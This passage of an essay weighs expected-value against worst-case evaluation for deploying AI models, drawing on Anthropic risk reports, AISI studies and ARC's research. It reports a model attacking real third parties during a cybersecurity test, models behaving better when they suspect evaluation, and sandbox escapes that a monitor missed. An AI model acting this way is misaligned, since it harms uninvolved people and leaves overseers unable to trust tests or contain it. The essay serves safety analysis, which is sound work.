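Developers nevertheless have to make decisions with the evidence there is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that severe misalignment which affects a model's behaviour across the board, and which nobody has noticed, is "very unlikely" in the models it covers. It bases this on four claims:

- Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
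- Experience with training processes that people designed adversarially suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The particular training processes behind these models are somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
- Anthropic's alignment assessment of the finished models makes it unlikely.

The first three claims are priors about training. None of them rules out the misalignment, so anyone applying the worst-case standard would reject the models before considering the remaining claims.

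The argument gets from "unlikely" to "very unlikely" only if the claims are reasonably independent. Suppose the odds of a sound model start at 4 to 1, and two pieces of evidence are each five times as probable if the model is sound as if it is bad. If they are independent, the odds become 100 to 1 and the probability of a bad model falls to about 1 per cent. If the second piece only repeats the first, the odds are 20 to 1 and the probability is nearly 5 per cent. Experience with earlier models and the assessment of the current one could overlap, since both depend partly on tests that a deceptive model might pass.

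A track record also takes a long time to build. By Laplace's rule of succession, which starts from the assumption that every failure rate is equally likely, the probability of failure after *n* successes in a row is

1 / (*n* + 2).

After 20 sound models, this is about 4.5 per cent, and it would take 98 to reach 1 per cent. The rule assumes that the next model resembles the earlier ones and that the earlier ones were all sound, which people might not know if the misalignment was hidden. Anthropic has other evidence, so its estimate can reasonably be lower, but a lower estimate has to rest mostly on that evidence.

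Outsiders have had limited means of checking this argument. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed it on behalf of the evaluation organisation METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on the report. Reviewers who have only the report can test its reasoning, but they must largely trust its account of experience with earlier models.

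In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable. Anthropic again rated the misalignment risk "low". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with the rating, but describes marginal judgements of this kind as ultimately "a function of vibes". This criticism identifies a gap in step 2, because an expected-value calculation requires a number, and "low" could mean 3 per cent or 0.01 per cent.

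### When the next model is different

A prior based on past models can fail because the next model is more capable. Anthropic lists this as a limitation of its own argument, noting that capabilities and tendencies might both change suddenly with scale.

Even if misalignment is becoming rarer, the risk may not be falling. In a report on Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, Anthropic judged it the best aligned model it had released so far, but put the overall risk higher than for its less capable predecessors. The model's greater skill at software and security tasks also made it better at getting around restrictions. If the probability of a bad model falls from 4 to 2 per cent while the damage it could do rises from 1,000 to 4,000, the expected damage doubles from 40 to 80.

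In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos 5 a security challenge on a simulated network, with internet access switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In one run, it tried to get malicious code into software belonging to people uninvolved in the exercise.

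In its later system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low" instead of "very low", attributing the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. This can be read as a success for the probabilistic approach, since new evidence moved the estimate in the right direction, and the worst-case standard has no estimate to update. But the correction came only after the model had acted against real people, and a prior that is corrected only after failures is much less useful when the first serious failure might be irreversible.

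### Tests that models recognise

Test results should correct a bad prior sooner, unless models behave differently when they know they are being tested. Anthropic looked for such an effect in Mythos 5.2, using tools that read a model's internal states. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the model's awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts. For earlier models, the figure was 36 per cent (Opus 5.5), 35 per cent (Mythos 5.1) and 32 per cent (Opus 5). cheema objects that Anthropic did not estimate how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

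AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives a higher figure for a different measure. In one alignment test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. Considering the possibility is much weaker than being convinced of it, and a cautious model might also consider it in real use.

The blogger peralice (2026) manipulated the belief directly in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. The experiment gave models a task with a tempting shortcut and, in half the conditions, added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 per cent. This is a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But a forecast based on Fable 5.1 would have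 missed almost all of the effect, and peralice had written about models' lack of situational awareness only four days earlier.

How much this weakens a clean record depends on how often the model suspects a test. Suppose a misaligned model misbehaves in one test out of ten when it suspects nothing, and never when it does suspect. An aligned model always behaves well. After 100 clean tests, the odds that the model is aligned rise by the following factors:

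| Share of tests in which the model suspects a test | Chance that a misaligned model passes all 100 | Odds of alignment multiply by |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.003% | about 38,000 |
| 43% | 0.3% | about 350 |
| 96% | 67% | 1.5 |

An evaluator who ignored test awareness would mistake a factor of 1.5 for one of 38,000. The last row probably undervalues AISI's tests, because a model that merely considers the possibility that it is being tested may still misbehave.

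Bad behaviour is much better evidence than good behaviour, because an aligned model has little reason to attack anyone in a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July incident in simulation for AISI. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on inadequate grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count undesired behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

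Newer models have behaved better in such tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because of improved training or because the models are aware of being evaluated. An evaluator who favours the training explanation will lower the probability of world 2, while one who favours the awareness explanation will leave it unchanged. Experiments like peralice's could help settle this, because they vary what the model believes while keeping the task the same.

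### What high stakes do to the calculation

These doubts would be a serious problem for expected value if it needed an accurate figure for world 2. In the catastrophic version of the table it does not, because the size of the loss settles most of the question. Let *p* be the probability of world 2. The ordinary method is worth

100(1 − *p*) − 1000*p* = 100 − 1100*p*,

and the hardened method is worth 80 − 50*p*. The hardened method is better when

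80 − 50*p* > 100 − 1100*p*,

that is, when *p* is above 20/1050, or about 1.9 per cent. Someone who maximizes expected value will therefore reject the ordinary method without any special aversion to bad outcomes or to ambiguity. The threshold depends on what the ordinary method costs in world 2:

| Payoff of the ordinary method in world 2 | The hardened method is better once *p* exceeds |
|---|---|
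| 0 | 40% |
| −1,000 | 1.9% |
| −10,000 | 0.2% |
| −1,000,000 | 0.002% |

If the evaluator used estimates of scheming for *p*, Carlsmith's 25 per cent and Belrose and Pope's 0.1 per cent would fall on opposite sides of the 1.9 per cent threshold. But the evaluator does not have to decide who is right. Someone who gives 90 per cent of their confidence to 0.1 per cent and the rest to 25 per cent should use

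0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.25 ≈ 0.026,

which is enough to choose the hardened method. In fact, giving the higher figure a little over 7 per cent of one's confidence would be enough. Doubt about the prior thus enters the average as a larger probability of disaster, and with stakes like these a small doubt goes a long way.

This choice still differs from maximin's, but it depends on the assumption that hardening contains the damage in world 2, so the safeguards deserve as much scrutiny as the prior.

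AISI's December report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. In one experiment, researchers told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a model can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, according to a Chinese news report on the study (凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026), Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45 per cent of the runs in which it made an attempt, against less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused in 64 per cent of all runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16 per cent of the total. The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the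 most complicated actions.

These rates are more relevant to what happens if a model turns against its owners. They don't measure how likely that is, because the researchers told the model to escape. Suppose that in world 2 the hardened method's safeguards fail with probability *q*, giving a payoff of −1000, and that the payoff is otherwise 30, as before.

| Chance that the safeguards fail in world 2 | Payoff of the hardened method in world 2 | Range of *p* in which it is the best option |
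|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 1.9% to 60% |
| 16% | −135 | 2.3% to 14% |
| 45% | −434 | 3.4% to 5.8% |

The lower rows are only illustrations, because escaping from a weak test sandbox is far from a catastrophe. They show that an evaluator who simply averages can decide not to deploy, as the pessimist does. If safeguards fail 45 per cent of the time, a 6 per cent probability for world 2 is enough to lead to that decision.

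Very high stakes would also make expected value depend on remote worlds almost as much as maximin does, which was Harsanyi's complaint about maximin. If the loss were a billion points, the choice between the ordinary and the hardened method would depend on whether the probability of that loss was above or below one in 50 million, and no experiment on training could show that it was below. Expected value still takes account of how improbable those worlds are. If not deploying leads to the same disaster with probability one in 1,000, because a rival deploys something worse, and the hardened method leads to it with probability one in 2,000, then the hardened method has the higher expected value when the loss is large enough. The two options tie under maximin because they share the same worst case.

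## Reasons for worst-case evaluation that do not rest on pessimism

Expected value handles remote worlds better than maximin does, but this doesn't count against using the worst-case standard for purposes other than choosing what to deploy. Christiano, its best-known defender, presents it as a research method. In *My research methodology* he says that his estimated 25 to 50 per cent chance of success is high enough that he is "very excited to gamble on it". Someone who maximises expected value would want such an estimate before starting a research project, but it would play no part in a maximin decision.

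Christiano's forecast isn't especially pessimistic either. When a commenter on the essay called catastrophic misalignment the default result of optimising for almost anything, he replied that it need not be the default result of people's attempts to build useful AI. He also gave "winging it" a much better chance than the commenter did of working until early AI systems had completely changed the situation.

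### Why the worst case may be easier to study

One attraction of worst-case evaluation is speed, since it is often easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to find out how it behaves in practice. In his essay, Christiano gives failure stories for three families of methods without running an experiment on any of them. Flawed stories can also be rejected quickly. In one, an AI predicts everything by simulating the world atom by atom. Christiano dropped this story when he noticed that the simulation would have to include the computer running it, which is impossible. He later found a version without the contradiction, in which the AI's concepts are merely unfamiliar to people.

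The worst-case standard also lets researchers work on toy cases, since a method that has to work everywhere has to work there. Real networks reason less tidily, but Christiano has not seen a method that works because a network is complicated, so he doubts that a method that fails on simple reasoning would succeed on messy reasoning. He finds it more plausible that a method could handle the simple cases and fail on the complex ones, and even then he would start with the simple ones.

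A method that holds up against a very wide range of failure stories has a good chance of working even if nobody can predict what future AI will look like or how fast it will arrive.

Christiano expects to learn something even if every method fails in the worst case. He would then try to combine the separate failure stories into an account of why alignment is impossible in the worst case, ideally by describing a simple situation in which misalignment seems inevitable. He would also count this as a victory, because it would show which extra assumptions about the world a working method needs. He thinks people in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often either solve a problem or come to understand why they can't, though he admits that the alignment problem is stated much less precisely than most problems in those fields.

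Someone who maximises expected value could accept all of this. They would change their mind if checking a failure story took as long as running an experiment, or if the methods that work in practice mostly relied on facts about real networks that toy cases leave out. Christiano takes the second possibility seriously, giving about a 50 per cent chance that no big theoretical insights are coming and that only empirical work matters. He therefore wants people to do theoretical and empirical work at the same time. Even if theory succeeds, he expects the applied work to end up orders of magnitude larger.

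### Failing soon after human level

Christiano and colleagues add a reason that sounds more pessimistic. They fear that a method which works for AI of roughly human ability may fail soon afterwards, before anyone has time to develop another. Any method that relies on AI being unable to outsmart people is an obvious candidate for this kind of failure. There may be little warning, because the failure is hard to study until AI is capable enough to cause it, and rapid progress would shorten the warning further. They therefore want methods that work however far developers scale up their models.

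This is a claim about probabilities, so an evaluator can put it into the catastrophic version of the table. In that version, if failures come without warning, the hardened method is preferable once the probability of the human simulator exceeds 1.9 per cent. Suppose that half of all failures give a warning in time for the evaluator to withdraw the AI, which then yields 50, the same as not deploying it. The threshold rises to about 3.7 per cent, and if nine failures in ten give such a warning, to about 16 per cent. Evidence that methods break down gradually and visibly would therefore weaken the argument a lot.

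Warnings are useful only if people can act on them. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), written when he became ARC's executive director, Christiano doubts that watching methods fail will suggest how to fix them. He thinks a model that would try to take over a government only needs to be smarter than one that tries to hack into a company to earn reward, and he sees nothing conceptually surprising between the two. If existing methods break down, he expects people could gain months or years to find new ones, but probably not decades, and those months would be chaotic. He concludes that people should do some of the thinking in advance.

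### Four more reasons, and what would defeat them

Shlegeris's *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* lists reasons for worst-case thinking that involve no opponent. The essay reports a suggestion from the AI safety researcher Mary Phuong to ask separately when people should believe that things will go badly and when they should concentrate on the worlds where things do. Someone can concentrate on those worlds without believing that things will go badly.

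**Generality.** Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, although usually nobody does. A method that keeps communication private under that assumption also works against any weaker eavesdropper. If they can't find such a method, they learn that they need some other way to keep people from reading the messages. Alignment researchers similarly look for methods that don't rely on tools for inspecting a model's internals, even though they expect to have some.

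An expected-value maximiser could accept this, since one solution to a hard problem may replace many solutions to easier ones. Shlegeris would give up the pessimistic assumptions if someone showed that they made the problem impossible. They might also have to be dropped if solving the problem under them took too many resources. The argument also requires the easier problems to be special cases of the hard one. This holds for eavesdroppers, because one who reads everything can do whatever a weaker one can, but it need not hold for worlds. For example, Option D from the discussion of regret, which is designed for human simulators, yields 90 if training produces them and 0 if it doesn't.

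Suppose the chance of avoiding disaster is a logistic function of how far progress on alignment exceeds the difficulty of the problem. This is an S-shaped curve, steepest in the middle, so extra progress helps most when the chance of success is near 50 per cent. If that chance is *s*, a small amount of extra progress raises it by about *s*(1 − *s*) times that amount. The factor is 0.25 when *s* is 50 per cent and about 0.01 when *s* is 1 or 99 per cent.

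Shlegeris uses the curve to explain why researchers who think disaster unlikely often work on surprisingly bad scenarios. To compare projects, one also has to multiply by the probability of each scenario. Here is an example in which the overall chance of disaster is about 12 per cent:

| Scenario | Probability | Chance of disaster in it | Expected gain per unit of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 79% | 1% | 0.008 |
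| Middling | 20% | 50% | 0.05 |
| Desperate | 1% | 99% | 0.0001 |

A researcher should work on the middling scenario, which is worse than they expect but far from the worst. The argument for this rests entirely on expected value, and it does not support rejecting a method because it fails in the desperate scenario. By the same reasoning, someone who puts the overall chance of disaster above 50 per cent should concentrate on scenarios that are better than they expect. Evidence that progress takes much less effort in the easy scenario, or that nothing would help in the middling one, would defeat the argument.

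**Many small risks.** Shlegeris doesn't think it very likely that a terrorist will join the team labelling an AI's training data and poison it, but guesses that there are about 100 scenarios as plausible as that one. If each has a probability of 0.1 per cent and they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5 per cent.

Each of these risks is far below the 1.9 per cent threshold for preferring the hardened method, but together they are far above it, assuming that each would cause the same loss and that hardening would contain it. Someone who maximises expected value should therefore add the risks up before dismissing them. They could stop worrying if the total were tiny, if a single safeguard with little downside dealt with most of the list, or if fixing each risk would give up more value than the expected loss from it.

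**Planners' optimism.** Shlegeris credits the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt with the point that people are generally too optimistic about their plans. This is a reason to correct an estimate. If developers' past failures were five times as common as they had predicted, an evaluator could treat a predicted 1 per cent chance of failure as 5 per cent and still average over the possible outcomes. If past forecasts had been accurate or too pessimistic, the correction would be unnecessary. An evaluator who has already made it shouldn't add extra caution for the same reason.

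### What to research and what to deploy

Suppose a researcher has 100 ideas for alignment methods. Five would work in practice, but only one of the five has no failure story. The other 95 would fail, and each has a failure story. Checking an idea on paper takes a week, and testing it by experiment takes 25 weeks.

In 100 weeks the researcher can check every idea on paper and find the one that survives. In the same time they could run only four experiments, and four ideas chosen at random would have about a 19 per cent chance of including a workable one. The worst-case standard is the better research strategy here, even though it discards four of the five workable ideas.

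An evaluator then has to decide whether to deploy one of the 99 rejected ideas. Its chance of working was 5 per cent before the check and is now about 4 per cent, since four of the 99 work. The researcher could use the rejection to decide where to stop looking, but it gives the evaluator hardly any new information. If the evaluator also has experimental results, those should count for much more.

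Wrongly rejecting a method also has different consequences in research and in evaluation. A researcher who rejects a workable idea can try another and return to the first one later. An evaluator who rejects a workable method loses its benefits and still has to choose something, perhaps while a less careful developer deploys instead. The evaluator also doesn't need the worst-case standard to save time, because there are only a few methods to consider and enough time to study each. There is much less reason to use toy cases, too, since the evaluator can test the actual model.

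Other reasons for worst-case evaluation do apply here. If many small risks add up, if planners are too optimistic, or if failures will come without warning, the evaluator should think disaster more probable or expect to lose more from it. Changing those probabilities and losses in the table can easily be enough to rule out the ordinary method, but it doesn't make a single failure story decisive.

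Passing the standard is not enough for deployment either. Christiano doesn't expect a proof of safety. At best he hopes for convincing arguments and some years in which people look for a plausible story of how the method could fail and don't find one. He would then want people to build the method and test it, because experiments could still expose failures nobody had imagined.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) illustrates a different approach to the deployment decision. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The sketch starts from an argument that high performance in training implies approximate alignment, and suggests combining it with evidence from tests and from the model's internals. If the arguments are independent, together they might make a decent case even if each has flaws.

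For example, if three independent arguments each have a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.8 per cent, which is below the threshold of 1.9 per cent. The combined argument still fails the worst-case standard, because someone can describe a world in which all three are wrong. As with Anthropic's four claims about its models, the weak point is the assumption of independence, since one hidden flaw could undermine all three arguments.

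### A builder-breaker game with probabilities

Abram Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* proposes a way to keep ARC's builder-breaker game without the worst-case standard. The builder may aim for a conclusion about probabilities. The breaker still looks for counterexamples, but the builder can answer one by stating an assumption that makes it improbable. The two then argue about whether the assumption is plausible enough.

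In Demski's example, a builder assumes that at least one of several coins will land heads, and the breaker points out that they could all land tails. With ten coins, the probability of all tails is about 0.1 per cent, which might still be too high if the stakes are extreme. With billions of coins, the counterexample isn't worth worrying about. Under ARC's original rules, the counterexample would count in both cases.

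The breaker can also argue that one improbable counterexample is a sign of many others like it, which together are too probable to ignore. This argument takes account of Shlegeris's point about small risks without letting any single counterexample rule out a method.

Because each assumption is a possible point of failure, Demski wants the builder to use as few as possible, and ideally to have redundant arguments for safety. Suppose three arguments each rely on a different pair of three assumptions. If only one assumption is false, one argument still holds. If each assumption is independently true with probability 0.9, both of a single argument's assumptions are true with probability 0.81, while at least one of the three arguments has true assumptions with probability of about 0.97. Demski warns that people could inflate such a safety margin by counting weak arguments.

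### Does the game lead researchers astray?

Alignment researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout) objected that the game encourages people to assume one speculative danger after another until they are exploring a "tiny and contorted part of solution-space", where they could lose touch with the real problem.

Turner imagines an AI that has learned only by predicting and imitating data, and whose developers now start rewarding it for approaching a diamond. The breaker will say that the AI might come to care about the reward instead of the diamond. Turner conjectures that a network at this stage has no detailed model of its own training, so the early rewards may strengthen its concept of a diamond first. If so, ordinary training might work, and an elaborate scheme to stop the AI modelling the reward would be wasted effort. Turner thinks people often conclude from the breaker's story that ordinary training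 is hopeless, when they should ask what conditions would make the story true and run experiments to find out.

Demski replied that the builder can make this argument within the game. In Demski's view, the game is a search in which players look more closely at whichever options seem promising and return to neglected ones when they get stuck. Players who treat every counterexample as fatal are playing it badly. If a disagreement depends on a testable assumption, the builder can test it as the next move.

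Turner largely accepted this, and said the complaint was about the game as Turner remembered people playing it, not the idealised version. They still disagreed about how much experiments can show. Demski doubts that results from today's models will hold for much more capable ones, and compares extrapolating from them to guessing what lies over the next hill by looking only at this side. But Demski would consider the worry about deceptive models basically solved if someone found a measure of simplicity and had good reason to think it excluded models of the training process.

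The reply works for Demski's version of the game but less well for ARC's original one, where a method can't be defended by arguing that a failure is improbable. On its website, the Alignment Research Center accepts much the same criticism of its own approach, which it says "may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic ML models". It thinks being able to consider many ideas quickly outweighs that drawback. This is a reasonable trade-off for one small organisation while others work on realistic models, but it would be a bad trade-off for the whole field.

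### What ARC has done with the standard

The Alignment Research Center still describes the worst-case methodology on its website, but its research now centres on estimating probabilities. Its paper *Competing with sampling* (2025) starts from a simple plan in which developers build a detector that labels a model's outputs as catastrophic or not, then train the model to make catastrophic outputs as rare as possible. But testing random inputs is far too slow when catastrophes are already rare.

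ARC hopes to do better by analysing how the network computes its outputs. Suppose the detector raises the alarm only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If analysis shows that they are independent, the probability of an alarm is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Estimating this directly would take about 10¹⁸ random inputs. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million.

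The general conjecture, called the matching sampling principle, is that every network, whatever its parameters, has an explanation that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random testing could in the same time. The explanation is at most roughly the size of the network, and people need not be able to understand it. The algorithm must work from the network's structure, without assuming that unchecked inputs resemble checked ones.

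"Any network" includes networks that training has made deceptive, so part of the worst-case aim remains. But accuracy is guaranteed only on average over randomly chosen questions about the network. A version closer to practice also averages over the random choices made in training, and it requires an algorithm that finds the explanation about as quickly as training finds the network.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by the ARC researcher Michael Winer, describes the eventual goal as training a model until its estimated rate of catastrophe is "acceptably small". This goal is probabilistic, and the evaluator's table has no reliable estimate of that kind.

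Winer also explains why the worst case remains difficult. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's parameters were scrambled like this, analysing the finished network would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to watch the network during training and record each structure as it forms. Winer says that many of the ideas for doing this are half-baked, and that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example.

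The main concrete result so far concerns networks that nobody has trained. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, study a basic type of network with random parameters. Their algorithm follows the statistical distribution of the signals from layer to layer, without running any inputs through the network. Let *n* be the number of units in each layer and ε the typical error. For a fixed number of layers, the time needed grows as

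- *n*²/ε² for random testing
- *n*/ε² for the new algorithm.

The new algorithm is therefore faster by a factor proportional to *n*. The proof assumes that the error is small enough relative to *n* and that the functions applied within each layer are polynomials. In experiments with a more common function and 256 units per layer, the best versions sometimes had less than a hundredth of the mean squared error of random testing for the same amount of computation. Their advantage grew as the events became rarer, which is encouraging for estimating the risk of catastrophes.

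But the theorem is about the average over random networks, so it gives no assurance about any particular trained network. Christiano says in a comment on *Returning to ARC* that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks. After five years, the worst-case standard has led to new mathematics and a more precise research goal, but not to an alignment method that meets the standard.

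Christiano's current case for the work is again an expected-value calculation. He sees a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and calls ARC's approach the most promising "backup plan" for that case. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 per cent. (His earlier estimate of 25 to 50 per cent was for a different goal and had no deadline.) Counting smaller benefits too, he estimates that the next few years of work would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent of its current level, for example from 20 to 19.6 per cent.

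On this reasoning, people should prefer another project if it would reduce the risk more for the same resources. They should also give up on ARC's approach if explaining a network turns out to be much harder than training it. Christiano thinks there is a somewhat less than even chance that finding explanations will be tractable. If ARC is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months.
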